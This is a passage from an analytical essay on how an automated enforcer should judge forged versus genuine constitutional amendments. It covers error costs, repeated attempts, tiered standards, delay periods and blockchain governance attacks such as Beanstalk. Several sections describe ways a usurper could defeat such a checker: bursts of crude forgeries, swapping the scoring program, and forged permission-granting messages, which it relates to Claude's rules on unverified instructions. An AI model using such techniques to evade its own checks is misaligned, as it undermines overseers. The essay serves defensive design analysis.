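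4. A false rejection may therefore be permanent too, and the people whom the old rule harms will go on bearing the harm.
5. Some of them may turn to force against an army that the enforcer controls, so *R* must include the people who would die.

In the invented example, if the majority needs 25 years to assemble again and prove its case, the cost of a false acceptance (*A*) is only twice the cost of a false rejection (*R*), and the standard of evidence falls to 67%. If both errors last equally long, it falls to 50%.

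One argument for treating false acceptance as the worse error doesn't depend on numerical estimates. If the system accepts a usurper's amendment abolishing the amendment procedure, the majority loses its power to change the constitution, as it would under a permanent false rejection, and is also governed by someone without authority. Where the existing constitution is tolerable, this false acceptance is therefore at least as bad as the worst false rejection. The argument fails where people's grievance is with the existing constitution itself, because the usurper's rules might be better than the old ones.

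### The Dorr Rebellion as a test

In 1841, only landowners could vote in Rhode Island, and the rebellion that Thomas Dorr led there supports much of the case against a strict standard. The state's charter had no amendment procedure, so the reformers could not hold another vote under its rules. Refusal mainly harmed people who had no say in the rule that excluded them, and some of them attacked the state arsenal within months.

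But the rebellion failed, and the state had a new constitution anyway about a year and a half after the reformers' ballot. A defender of strictness could call this the kind of delay described in the fourth step, with one bad episode in the middle. The delay was short because the old government could change its mind and call its own convention. An automated system that strictly enforced the charter would have rejected that convention's work too, and if rebels had attacked the arsenal again, the force defending it could not have reconsidered.

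Wrongly accepting the reformers' claim might also have done less harm than usual. If they had invented their majority, a minority would have imposed a constitution on the state. But that constitution gave most men the vote, so the public could have removed the impostors at the next election. An enforcer that considered only the risk of forgery would have overlooked this chance to correct the mistake.

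One rebellion cannot show how often rejected majorities turn to violence. The reformers also counted their own ballots, so the case shows only how people who believe they are a majority may react. Iowa's opponents of liquor and Virginia's Democrats reacted more peacefully by going back to court, and both could still pursue their aims through ordinary politics. These few cases fit the idea that force becomes likely when people have no other way to get what they want, but they can't establish it. They suggest that *R* depends heavily on what other options a rejected majority has.

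### Repeated attempts

So far this section has considered a single decision, but both usurpers and majorities can try more than once. If an enforcer accepts 0.1% of fake amendments and a usurper makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Repeated attempts also help a genuine majority. If the enforcer wrongly rejects 25% of genuine amendments, the chance that it rejects the same one in three independent attempts is 0.25^3, or about 1.6%.

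The second calculation assumes that each rejection has a separate, random cause. If the enforcer cannot read a state's old paper records, or has learned to give less weight to evidence in a regional dialect, repeated attempts fail for the same reason and the rate stays at 25%. Real systems would probably have both kinds of fault. Suppose that 5% of genuine amendments always fail and the others fail 21% of the time at random, which gives 25% overall. After three attempts the enforcer has still rejected about 6%, most of which it will never accept. A designer who saw only the first-attempt rate could not tell these situations apart.

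Usurpers also benefit from being able to try more often. A legislature may need years to reach another two-thirds vote, while someone with access to the official channel can send a thousand messages in an afternoon. To keep the total risk from 1,000 attempts at 1%, the enforcer could accept only about one fake in 100,000. In the bell-curve model, lowering the false acceptance rate that far raises false rejection from 54% to 90% when genuine scores are around 3, and from 3% to 23% when they are around 5.

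Limiting the number of attempts would have fewer drawbacks. At one submission a month, 1,000 attempts would take 83 years, and a usurper who tried every month for ten years would have about an 11% chance of success. But an opponent could then block a genuine amendment by using up each month's submission on an obvious fake, unless each official entitled to submit had a separate allowance. Punishment also limits attempts, since an imprisoned forger cannot keep submitting. This is the deterrence Kaplow describes, but it would do little against a president who controls the prosecutors.

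The enforcer can also multiply together the likelihood ratios of successive submissions about the same vote and accept only when the product reaches 1,000. A fake then has at most a 0.1% chance of ever passing, however often the usurper resubmits it. If the enforcer judged each submission separately, every message would give the usurper a new chance of up to 0.1%. The limit on the product holds because the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 over all the results that fakes can produce. In the earlier table, 1% of fakes reach 80, 2% reach 6, 27% reach about 0.22 and 70% reach about 0.03, which gives a weighted average of 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 1,000 at most one time in 1,000, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville extends this limit to a running product.

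The running product also suits a genuine majority, because each new piece of independent evidence adds to the last. Sending the same file again adds nothing, since its likelihood ratio the second time is 1. The method has two gaps. First, the usurper can start a new calculation by claiming that a new vote was held. Second, the limit holds only if the enforcer has correctly estimated what this usurper can forge, and a usurper who learns from each rejection will do better than the estimate.

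### Precautions that create risks of their own

In *The Constitution of Risk*, Vermeule treats constitution-making as the management of political risks, and argues that designers should weigh all of them instead of guarding against the worst one. He examines the instinct designers may have to err on the side of strictness when changing a constitution.

Vermeule's first chapter, *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, sets out the opposing view as favourably as he can. In the 1780s, the pamphleteer Brutus offered as an axiom that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that could injure them. David Hume had advised designers of governments to suppose that every man is a knave. Vermeule finds two respectable reasons behind such maxims. First, bad officials may do more damage than good officials do good, so designers should give the bad ones extra weight. Second, designers may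 have no sound estimate of how many officials are bad, so they might choose the arrangement with the least bad worst case.

Against this, according to Harvard Law School's *Cautious precautionary principle*, Vermeule argues that rules meant to prevent official abuse can create or worsen the risks they are meant to avoid. Posner, in *Adrian Vermeule on The Constitution of Risk*, gives the example of *Noel Canning*, in which a federal appeals court limited the president's power to fill posts while the Senate is in recess. The judges seemed to fear that presidents would bypass the Senate altogether, and overlooked the risk that important offices would stay empty. Vermeule (2012), in *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law*, finds the same objection among early defenders of national power such as Alexander Hamilton, and later among supporters of the New Deal.

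A very strict enforcer could backfire in this way. Officials who have seen it reject a valid amendment might quietly build an override for the next emergency, and a usurper could then use the override without forging anything. The same strictness would also protect an incumbent who is already abusing power. How much weight these possibilities deserve is open to dispute. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of the book, is highly sceptical and points out that Vermeule himself considers it only a remote possibility that limits on presidents might provoke them to abuse power.

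The better precautionary reply is that a safeguard has to exist before anyone needs it. Vermeule describes the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's worry that the United States could suffer a presidential or military coup, and Ackerman's view that courts intervene too late to prevent one. This reasoning applies more strongly to an automated enforcer, because its mistake might leave no institution able to correct it.

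The two reasons behind Hume's maxim lead to different standards of evidence. The formula already accounts for the disproportionate damage bad officials do, through a large *A*. Planning for the worst case replaces the formula. Any purported amendment might be fake, however good the evidence, so an enforcer that plans for the worst case must always reject if false acceptance is the worse error. The constitution could then never be amended, which few people who recommend caution want.

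Designers can be cautious in a more workable way by using the formula with the least favourable figures that seem plausible. Suppose they think *A* is between 2 and 50 times *R*, and that between a half and nine tenths of purported amendments are genuine. The most cautious combination of these figures requires a likelihood ratio of 50, and the least cautious about 0.2. The two checks in the earlier example can reach 80, so even the most cautious designers could accept an amendment with good evidence. Vermeule's objection still applies to how they chose the figures. If they count every way in which a forgery could do harm, but leave overrides, entrenched incumbents and violence out of *R*, both ends of the range will be too high.

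### Where amendment is already difficult

The United States shows how the surrounding rules affect *R*. Albert counts about 12,000 attempts to amend the constitution and 27 successes, or about 0.2%. That figure reflects how hard it is to get an amendment far enough for an enforcer to have anything to judge. It is not the base rate, because nearly all the failures were proposals that nobody claimed had passed. Any thirteen states can block an amendment. The three-quarters rule became harder to satisfy as the number of states grew, and Albert cites Rosalind Dixon's estimate that a threshold of about 62%, or 31 of today's 50 states, would be equivalent to the original one. He calls the constitution "constructively unamendable", meaning that people can amend it in theory but not in practice.

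A strict standard of evidence adds to this difficulty. If a country completes one amendment every 25 years, and its enforcer wrongly and permanently rejects a quarter of them, the average wait rises to about 33 years. Supporters also cannot easily rebuild a rare coalition, so *R* is larger than in a state that amends its constitution every few years. A larger *R* lowers the standard of proof, but the base rate raises it. If forgers are equally active in both countries, genuine amendments make up a smaller share of those presented to the enforcer where they are rarer, so the formula requires stronger proof.

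American amendments usually leave many independent records, since Congress and at least 38 states must act, mostly in public. An enforcer might therefore apply a very strict standard of evidence while rejecting few genuine amendments. But the most recent amendment would have been hard to judge. Congress proposed it in 1789 and the states finished ratifying it in 1992, so the enforcer would have had to authenticate records from two centuries earlier.

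The cost of rejection can also change while the text stays the same. Albert notes that the country adopted four amendments in less than a decade in the early twentieth century. Observers then worried that amendment had become too easy, and some members of Congress proposed making it harder. Designers who estimated *R* in 1920 would have thought of a false rejection as a brief setback, and their standard would have been too strict a century later. Designers must also decide how much to value the power of amendment itself. Albert, following the radical writer William Cobbett, regards taking part in making the laws as the right on which all others depend, and the right to amend the constitution as central to it. James Madison thought that frequent amendment would weaken public respect for the constitution. A designer who agrees with Albert will give *R* a higher value than one who agrees with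 Madison, and will accept an amendment on weaker evidence.

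## Standards that vary with an amendment's content and support

The cost formula gives different evidential standards for different amendments because some errors do far more harm than others. A forged amendment that renames a ministry does little harm, but a forged repeal of the term limit may keep a usurper in power for decades. An enforcer that applies one standard to every amendment will require too much proof for the renaming, too little for the repeal, or both.

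The bell-curve model, with genuine scores around 3, shows how large the waste is. In an invented example, an enforcer judges 200 amendments on minor matters and 200 that extend a ruler's term, and half of each group are genuine and half are fake. Every false rejection does 1 unit of harm. A false acceptance does 1 unit of harm on a minor matter and 20 units when it extends a term.

| | Minor: genuine rejected | Minor: fakes accepted | Term extension: genuine rejected | Term extension: fakes accepted | Total cost |
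|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate standard for each kind | 7 | 7 | 31 | 0.6 | 57 |
| The best single standard | 24 | 1 | 24 | 1.1 | 71 |

Errors under the best single standard cause about a quarter more harm than errors under two separate standards. Most of the increase comes from minor amendments, because the enforcer rejects 24 genuine ones instead of 7 to guard against forgeries that would have done little harm.

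### Stricter proof for the most dangerous changes

People who write constitutions face the same problem when they set the required majority. Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, argue that one moderately difficult rule for a whole constitution can be too demanding for a formula that divides tax revenue, which may need frequent correction, and too easy for the rules on elections and courts. They recommend making most provisions fairly easy to change and reserving a higher tier for the few that form what they call the democratic minimum core, the provisions on which competitive elections depend.

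South Africa's constitution has three tiers, set out in section 74.

| What the amendment changes | Support required |
|---|---|
| Most provisions | Two thirds of the National Assembly |
| The Bill of Rights and certain provincial matters | Two thirds of the Assembly and six of the nine provinces |
| The founding values, and section 74 itself | Three quarters of the Assembly and six of the nine provinces |

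These tiers set the required majority. An enforcer could also use them to set the standard of evidence, demanding stronger proof of changes that are harder to pass. Its designers would then not have to decide which provisions matter most. Amendments on the higher tiers are also recorded in more places, because provinces must vote as well as the Assembly. As with American ratifications, though, an enforcer that checked each province's record separately would often reject an amendment that exactly six provinces had supported, so it should weigh the records together.

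Section 74 is itself in the top tier of protection against amendment, and an enforcer needs the same protection. A usurper who cannot forge a repeal of the term limit might forge a less conspicuous amendment, such as one that moves the national archive into the president's office or changes which official certifies votes. Once in effect, it would make the next forgery easier. So any amendment that makes another easier to prove should have to meet at least the standard of proof that applies to the other.

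Someone must still assign each amendment to a tier, and a usurper will draft the text to fall in the lowest one. Dixon and Landau point out that a government can restrict free speech without touching the clause that protects it, by changing who regulates the media or by weakening the courts that hear defamation cases. They also describe Kim Lane Scheppele's account of Hungary, where the ruling party could defend each change by pointing to a similar law in another democracy, but together the changes made the party very hard to remove. A fixed list of protected clauses would miss much of this. Dixon and Landau therefore favour a broad principle protecting the democratic order, combined with specific rules for proven dangers such as the removal of term limits.

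Specific rules are easier for a machine to apply and harder to dispute. The broad principle catches more, but it gives the enforcer the kind of discretion that would have made it take sides in Virginia's redistricting dispute. Mistakes have smaller consequences here, though, because an enforcer that wrongly calls an amendment dangerous requires more proof of the vote, whereas one with power to reject undemocratic amendments would overrule the vote itself. The enforcer could also compare each new amendment with all the others of the past few years, so that a usurper would gain less by splitting one large change into ten small ones. Designers would have to avoid putting every amendment in the top tier, because that would bring back the single strict standard.

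Researchers have started to apply the idea to rules that bind AI systems. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, imagines buildings in which AI agents act for tenants, owners and energy suppliers under a shared set of higher rules. A separate system would check each decision and block any command that broke those rules. Designers would choose how hard each rule is to amend, so that people could easily revise a heating tariff but not the rules protecting occupants. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has tested the scheme. Ghoroghi also writes that existing ways of encoding rules can record which rules belong at which level but offer no theory for deciding this. The paper leaves open what happens when the checking system wrongly blocks something.

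In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) raise a similar question but do not settle it: which changes to the written principles that a country might use to train its own AI model need a higher threshold? In their simulation, the document stayed stable even when half of the participating citizens had bad intentions, provided that people with good intentions held three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. If that result carries over, a tiered system would depend heavily on whoever assigns the tiers.

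### Easier acceptance for limits on power

Designers could also set a lower standard for amendments that limit a ruler's power than for those that extend it. In the invented state, a forged amendment that shortens the president's term from eight years to six would bring an early election. Accepting it would harm the country, but voters could re-elect the president and the legislature could restore the old term, whereas a forged extension might leave no one able to undo it.

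The AI company Anthropic has published a rule of this kind in *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. When Claude cannot verify who sent an instruction, it should be more cautious if the instruction unlocks behaviour than if it tells Claude to be more conservative. Suppose a business has allowed Claude to swear in its application, and a message in the user's part of the conversation, claiming to come from that business, tells it not to. Claude can comply. If the message instead grants a new permission, Claude should treat it as coming from an ordinary user.

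Anthropic's reason is that a user could have asked Claude not to swear anyway, so it does not matter who sent the message. That reasoning applies only when anyone present has the authority to make the request. No private citizen may shorten a president's term, so a forged amendment that does so still takes the decision away from the legislature. A lower standard for limits on power therefore has to rest on mistakes doing less harm. Anthropic also rejects the idea that doing less is automatically safe, and regards excessive caution as a risk as real as harmfulness.

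The rule can fail when an amendment restricts a ruler's opponents. Suppose a purported amendment bars anyone convicted of insulting the president from standing for election. It contains only restrictions, so an enforcer that looked only for new permissions would accept it on weak evidence. Since the president appoints the prosecutors, he could then choose his rivals. Anthropic's text allows businesses to limit what Claude does for users, but not to turn it against the users' basic interests. An enforcer could apply a similar distinction by asking whose power an amendment limits, and whether it would make officeholders easier or harder to remove.

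Ecuador's courts showed what happens without that distinction. Its constitution requires a constituent assembly, a body elected to write constitutional text, for any amendment that restricts rights. Dixon and Landau recount that in 2014 the Constitutional Court let the legislature remove presidential term limits by the easiest procedure, reasoning partly that this expanded voters' right to choose and politicians' right to stand again. When a new president, Lenín Moreno, wanted to restore the limits in 2017, there was a credible threat that the court would call this a restriction of rights and require a constituent assembly. A rule meant to protect citizens had thus made presidential term limits easier to remove than to restore. Moreno used a questionable manoeuvre to schedule a referendum before the court could rule.

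Removing a power can also be dangerous when the country is about to need it. Suppose the president may call up the reserves without a vote if a foreign army crosses the border, and the enforcer receives a message that the legislature has repealed this power. The repeal limits the president, so the enforcer accepts it on weak evidence. But a neighbouring state forged the message, and it invades the next morning. The legislature can restore the power once it meets, but by then the capital may have fallen. Generals planning a coup could similarly forge an amendment that removes the president from the chain of command.

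Anthropic makes a comparable exception for Claude, which should by default direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever a business instructs. An enforcer could keep the strict standard for amendments that remove defence or emergency powers. But rulers who want to stay in power often rely on emergency powers, so the exception would protect some of the powers that a worried majority most wants to remove.

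Both examples suggest that an amendment's direction is a poor stand-in for what designers care about, whether the people with the right to amend the constitution could quickly reverse a false acceptance. A shorter presidential term usually passes that test. A ban on opposition candidates fails it because the ban shapes the next legislature. A repeal of emergency powers during an invasion also fails it. To use the test directly, designers would have to predict each amendment's effects. That is harder than reading whether an amendment grants or removes a power, and it gives a usurper more to dispute.

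### What the size of the majority can change

Some blockchains already adjust the requirements for changing their own rules according to how people vote. The software of Tezos and Polkadot, like that of the DAOs, counts the votes and carries out the result, in this case by updating itself with the approved change. Voting power depends on how many of the network's tokens people hold or represent.

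A Tezos amendment needs 80% of the yes and no votes, and turnout must reach a quorum. Under the formula Tezos adopted in 2019, the quorum depends on a running average of past turnout:

quorum = 20% + 0.5 × average turnout

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest turnout

Suppose the average is 60%, so the quorum is 50%. If holders of 45% of the voting power vote yes and nobody else votes, the amendment fails. If holders of another 5% vote no, turnout reaches 50%, 90% of the votes are in favour, and the amendment passes, so opponents do better by not voting. The running average limits this tactic, because each failed vote at 45% turnout lowers the next quorum. The quorum falls to 48.5%, then 47.3%, and on the sixth attempt it is just below 45% and the amendment passes. A boycott still works if it keeps turnout below 40%, because the quorum then settles at 20% plus half of turnout, which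 is more than the turnout itself.

Polkadot's original system, which it replaced in 2023, adjusted the share of yes votes instead. When a member of the public had made the proposal, it passed if

no votes / √turnout < yes votes / √electorate

When the network's elected council had backed the proposal unanimously, the two square roots changed places. The formulas give these requirements.

| Turnout | Yes votes needed, public proposal | Yes votes needed, unanimous council |
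|---|---|---|
| 4% | 83% | 17% |
| 25% | 67% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A small group could not pass its own proposal when few others voted, but a proposal with the council's full support could pass against a large majority of those voting, which created an incentive to capture the council. The system Polkadot has used since 2023 sorts proposals into categories by how much they could change. The required approval and support start high and fall over a 28-day decision period, more slowly in the more powerful categories.

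In 2023, Tezos voters rejected a package of changes called Oxford and later accepted a revised version. Polkadot voters regularly refuse requests for money from the network's shared treasury. These are not false rejections, because the proposals lacked the support the rules required. The software records every vote as it happens, so it never has to judge whether a reported vote took place. The two networks show how to vary the required majority automatically, but their records therefore can't be used to measure how a standard of evidence should vary.

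If an enforcer copied the Tezos formula, it would lower its standard of proof each time it rejected an amendment. Lowering the quorum in Tezos requires many people with voting power to stay away, but a usurper could lower the enforcer's standard with almost no effort by submitting a burst of crude forgeries for it to reject.

A safer way to let support affect proof is to require the enforcer to establish only that the required majority was reached, which is easier when the real majority was much larger. Suppose an amendment in the invented state needs 134 of 200 votes. The enforcer picks 60 legislators at random, asks how they voted, and accepts the amendment if at least 49 say they voted for it. The chance of wrongly accepting an amendment that got only 133 votes would be under 1%, as would the chance of wrongly rejecting one that got 180. An amendment that passed with exactly 134 votes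 would almost certainly fail this check, so the enforcer would have to question nearly every legislator to confirm it.

The required majority and the chance of a false acceptance stay the same, and only the amount of checking changes. A usurper gains nothing by claiming a bigger victory, because the sample would expose the false claim. The calculation assumes that the legislators answer truthfully and that the usurper cannot predict or influence who is asked. Narrow majorities still need the most proof, as they do when each vote is verified separately.

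### Who may change the standard

Every scheme described so far fails if a usurper can lower the standard before using it. El Salvador's ruling party similarly loosened the country's amendment procedure in 2024 and 2025. The constitution had required one legislature to adopt an amendment by a simple majority and the next to ratify it by two thirds. It also contained six provisions against consecutive presidential terms, including one that forbade amending the rules on presidential succession.

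In April 2024, after the election for the next legislature, El Salvador's outgoing legislature voted to add a shortcut to Article 248, the amendment rule, that would let a single legislature ratify its own amendments by a three-quarters vote. One of the sponsors, Ana Figueroa, described this as "adding one more lock", according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency* (2024). The ruling party, Nuevas Ideas, could easily meet the new threshold, since it had just won 54 of the 60 seats in the next legislature and needed only 45.

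The new legislature ratified the change in January 2025 by 57 votes to three. Amnesty International's *Ratification of the constitutional reform deepens the risk of human rights abuses* (2025) warned that it would drastically reduce the space for public debate about such decisions. On 31 July the legislature used the shortcut, again by 57 votes to three, to lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish term limits, which allows President Nayib Bukele to run again indefinitely. El Salvador Now's *From Term Limits to No Limits* (2025), a reposted article by the constitutional lawyer Daniel Olmedo, recounts that the legislature adopted and ratified the amendments in three hours and 47 minutes.

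El Salvador's legislature still uses this shortcut. In March 2026 it adopted an amendment permitting life imprisonment for murderers, rapists and terrorists, and the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Acuerdo de Reforma Constitucional N° 6* (2026) provides for the same legislature to ratify it.

#### Requiring both the old standard and the new one

One remedy is to require any change to the standard to satisfy both the old standard and the new one. A usurper who wants to lower the standard then needs a forgery good enough to pass the old one. A faction that wants to raise the standard so that nobody can undo its work must first produce proof that meets the higher one. The same rule, applied to the required majority, would stop a party with 70% of the seats from raising the threshold to 80% to protect its own laws.

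The remedy would not have stopped the change in El Salvador. The 57 votes in January 2025 met both the old two-thirds rule and the new three-quarters rule, and two legislatures had approved the text. The change removed the election between the two votes, which gave voters a chance to react and required a party to keep its majority over time. A threshold cannot replace that election when one party holds 90% of the seats.

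Two other checks might have worked. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas Reforms Constitution, Despite Timeline Prohibitions* (2024), a reposted newspaper report, explains that earlier rulings by the country's constitutional judges required voters to know about a proposed amendment before they elected the legislature that would ratify it. This amendment was proposed after the election. An enforcer that followed those rulings strictly would have rejected the new Article 248, and the later amendments would have failed with it. Virginia's court voided the state's redistricting amendment for much the same reason.

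The new Article 248 also kept the ban on amending the rules about presidential re-election. Olmedo argues that the July amendments can therefore be said to break limits that the government itself had left in place. Under the procedural standard, an enforcer reading the text would have called them fake, even with perfect proof of all 57 votes. A more careful government could have used the shortcut to delete the ban and then abolished the term limits in a separate amendment. To block this, the enforcer would have to treat the ban as also forbidding its own deletion.

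Stronger proof of the vote would not have changed this, because nobody doubted the count. It might matter if a smaller party in the same situation tried to fake the three-quarters vote. The ruling party relied on certificates from the official gazette to ratify the July amendments the day they were adopted, according to El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025). A government that controls the gazette could get certificates for a vote that never happened almost as easily. An enforcer given only a few hours would have little time to look for better proof.

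#### Repairing a standard that is too strict

The double requirement can prevent an honest majority from fixing a standard that is too strict. In the bell-curve model, the one-in-a-million standard rejects 96% of genuine amendments with scores around 3. An amendment to lower the standard must pass the same test, so it has a 4% chance of success. Trying again will not help if the failures share a cause, such as the loss of a required signing key.

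These numbers slightly understate a legislature's chances, because it can plan its evidence. It can announce the repair vote in advance, invite every record office to watch, and have each member confirm the vote in person. In the model, evidence that good could cut the rejection rate to 40%. A majority that relies on an old archive, or whose opponents hold the records, could not do this.

Designers could exempt repairs from the old standard, but then a usurper would present every attack as a repair. They could instead let the standard fall slowly if the enforcer accepts no amendment for many years, much as the requirements on Polkadot fall during a vote. That would free a majority trapped by a lost key, but an incumbent who could block genuine amendments would also know when the standard would be weakest. Stopping the fall at a fairly demanding minimum would reduce this danger, though the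 majority would still have to wait for the standard to fall.

Testing a stricter standard before it takes effect is easier than removing an impossible one afterwards. The legislature could pass a harmless amendment, such as a spelling correction, and submit it with ordinary evidence. If the enforcer would reject it under the new standard, the old standard stays. One trial can reveal an impossible requirement but not a false rejection rate of 25%, so it would be worth also running the new standard on the records of past amendments.

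The double requirement also has to cover the program that scores the evidence, as well as the cut-off. Otherwise, an engineer who cannot change the cut-off might replace the program with one that gives forgeries higher scores, while the official standard stayed the same. However, if every software update needed a two-thirds vote, engineers could not fix security faults in time. One compromise is to keep a large set of genuine and forged records and run the old and new versions on it. If the new version accepts any forgery that the old one rejected, or rejects any genuine amendment that the old one accepted, the update counts as a change to the standard and needs the legislature's approval. Whoever chooses the test records would then have some power over the standard, and an update could still contain a flaw that none of the stored forgeries would reveal.

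## Delay before an amendment takes effect

A delay period is the time between the enforcer accepting an amendment and the amendment taking effect. Suppose the invented state has a delay period of 30 days. The message repealing the term limit arrives nine days before the president's eighth year ends, so even if the enforcer accepts it, the old limit still applies on the last day and the president has to leave. A forger would have to send the message at least three weeks earlier, and any legislator might announce during the delay that no vote took place.

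A delay prevents a false acceptance only if, before it ends, someone notices the fraud, can tell others about it, and gets the amendment cancelled. If the usurper has already arrested the legislators or closed the newspapers, a 30-day delay only postpones the usurpation.

### How the chance of exposure grows with time

Suppose people expose hidden frauds at a constant daily rate *r*, and the enforcer cancels every amendment they expose as fake. The chance that a fake amendment survives a delay of *T* days is then e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718. The rates in this table are invented.

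| Exposure rate | Survives 7 days | Survives 30 days | Survives 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a day | 50% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5% a day | 70% | 22% | 1% |
| 1% a day | 93% | 74% | 41% |

A usurper who cuts the daily exposure rate from 10% to 1% raises the chance of getting through a 30-day delay unexposed from 5% to 74%. That chance depends only on the product of the exposure rate *r* and the delay *T*, so the designers would need a delay of 300 days to bring it back to 5%.

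The rate at which a fake amendment is exposed is unlikely to stay constant. If a usurper needs five days to take over the newsrooms, the rate might be 10% a day for those five days and 1% a day afterwards. A fake would then survive 30 days 47% of the time and 60 days 35% of the time. Most of the protection comes from the first few days, and each later day adds much less.

Exposing a fraud may also fail to stop the amendment. If exposure leads to cancellation only 80% of the time, a fraudulent amendment has a 24% chance of surviving a 30-day delay, even at an exposure rate of 10% per day. Doubling the delay lowers that only to 20%, whereas raising the chance of cancellation to 95% lowers it to 10% without a longer delay.

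Waiting also harms a genuine majority, which must live under the old rule longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a usurpation would last 50 years, that a day without a genuine amendment does as much harm as a day of usurpation, and that 1 in 100 accepted amendments is fake. An extra day of delay is worthwhile as long as the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm to genuine majorities. At an exposure rate of 10%, the best delay is about 29 days. At 1% it is about 61 days, because exposure takes longer. At 0.5% it is zero, because even the first day does more harm than it prevents. Suppression therefore lengthens the best delay up to a point, beyond which no delay is worthwhile.

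### The Beanstalk attack

In April 2022 an attacker robbed Beanstalk, a blockchain organisation that had a waiting period. Beanstalk issued Bean, a digital currency meant to be worth one US dollar. Its members could change its software by voting, and their voting power depended on what they had deposited. Besides the standard process for changes, there was an emergency route that let a proposal with two thirds of the votes take effect 24 hours after it was submitted. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reconstructs the attack from the blockchain's records.

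1. The attacker deposited some Beans to gain the right to make proposals, then submitted one that would transfer the organisation's assets to the attacker.
2. The attacker presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine. The developers noticed it during the 24 hours and thought it "very strange", they said afterwards, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, but they did not recognise an attack.
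3. On 17 April, after the 24 hours had passed, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A borrower must repay such a loan within the same blockchain transaction, and needs no collateral.
4. The attacker exchanged the money for tokens that carried votes, deposited them, and voted for the proposal. It now had more than 78% of the votes.
5. The attacker immediately used the emergency route, and the software transferred the assets.
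6. The attacker repaid the loan out of what the software had released and kept about $76 million.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million in total. Emptying the account took 13 seconds, according to *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022).

The waiting period failed because it ran from the submission of the proposal instead of from the vote. For 24 hours members saw an odd proposal without enough support to pass, and the wait was over by the time it had that support. The developers were able to stop the software, since they paused it and switched off voting straight after the theft. Had the 24 hours started after the vote, they would have seen a strange proposal with 78% support and had a day to act. The attacker would also have had to repay the loan before the proposal released any money.

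Under Beanstalk's rules as written, the borrowed votes counted and the proposal reached the required majority. A stricter standard of evidence might not have helped, because the vote was real. A delay can still help in such a case by giving people time to react to an unexpected result, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), reports that many protocols now put a delay between a proposal's submission and the start of voting, and that software generally fixes each member's voting power before voting begins. A flash loan, which lasts for a single transaction, therefore comes too late to add voting power.

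Members of Indexed Finance, another such organisation, had time to react to two attacks in November 2023. The first attacker bought voting tokens over about ten hours and proposed to take control of the treasury. One of the founders publicly asked users to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. The attacker had sold the tokens before voting closed, so anyone could have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did. Six days later a second attacker with more tokens made a new proposal, and there were too few votes to defeat it. The members' only leverage was an earlier proposal of their own, which would have locked the treasury away forever before the attacker could reach it. The attacker settled for about $10,000. People noticed both attacks and spoke freely, but they had enough votes to stop only the first, and Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the organisation's escape to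 luck.

### How long people need to respond

A delay has to last long enough for people to discover the fraud and act on it. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, catalogued 705 attacks and failures on blockchains between 2016 and 2026. For 52 cases in which someone intervened, they verified who acted and how long it took to contain the damage.

| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain the damage |
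|---|---|---|
| A few people holding special keys | 38 | About 30 minutes |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes |
| A vote or similar collective decision | 5 | Days to weeks |

These times are measured from the first credible alert, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed the theft. The 2022 theft of about $625 million from the Ronin network went undetected for six days. The figure for votes comes from only five cases, and in two of them others had frozen the funds before the collective decision. The thefts also took place on public ledgers, where missing money is easier to see than a forged record of a legislative vote. The times are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of authority than for setting the length of a delay.

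If a legislature needs ten days to assemble and cancel a forged amendment, a 30-day delay helps only if the forgery is exposed in the first 20 days. At an exposure rate of 10% a day, the forgery would have a 14% chance of taking effect, compared with 5% if the legislature could cancel it immediately. If a council could suspend the amendment within a day, the chance would be about 6%. A seven-day delay would give no protection if only the legislature could act.

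Designers could give a small body the power to suspend an amendment quickly and leave the decision to cancel it to the legislature. The small body could misuse this power to delay genuine amendments, so designers might limit it to one ten-day suspension per amendment. A message cancelling an amendment can also be forged. The enforcer can accept a short suspension on weak evidence because a mistake delays the amendment by only a few days, but it should require strong proof before it cancels an amendment permanently.

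The suspension can also be narrow. In the 52 cases, interventions that affected one account or feature contained the damage in a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 minutes for those that stopped a whole service or network, and they were no less successful. An enforcer could likewise hold back one doubtful amendment while still applying the rest of the constitution.

The power to intervene must still exist when someone discovers the fraud. Balancer, a trading service, had built some of its pools of money so that the power to pause them expired after a fixed time. When attackers targeted the service in November 2025, according to Elem and Talmon, the team paused the newer pools but could not pause those whose period had run out. Similarly, a legislature that can cancel an amendment only during the 30-day delay cannot cancel it if a witness comes forward on day 31.

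### Waiting for evidence instead of a date

A fixed delay makes a well-documented amendment wait as long as a doubtful one. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that stops once the evidence is strong enough to decide. The enforcer multiplies the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence as they arrive, as it does when judging repeated submissions, but it now has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Let *a* be the tolerated rate of false acceptance and *b* the tolerated rate of false rejection.

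- If the running product reaches (1 − *b*) / *a*, accept the amendment.
- If it falls to *b* / (1 − *a*), reject it.
- Otherwise, keep gathering evidence.

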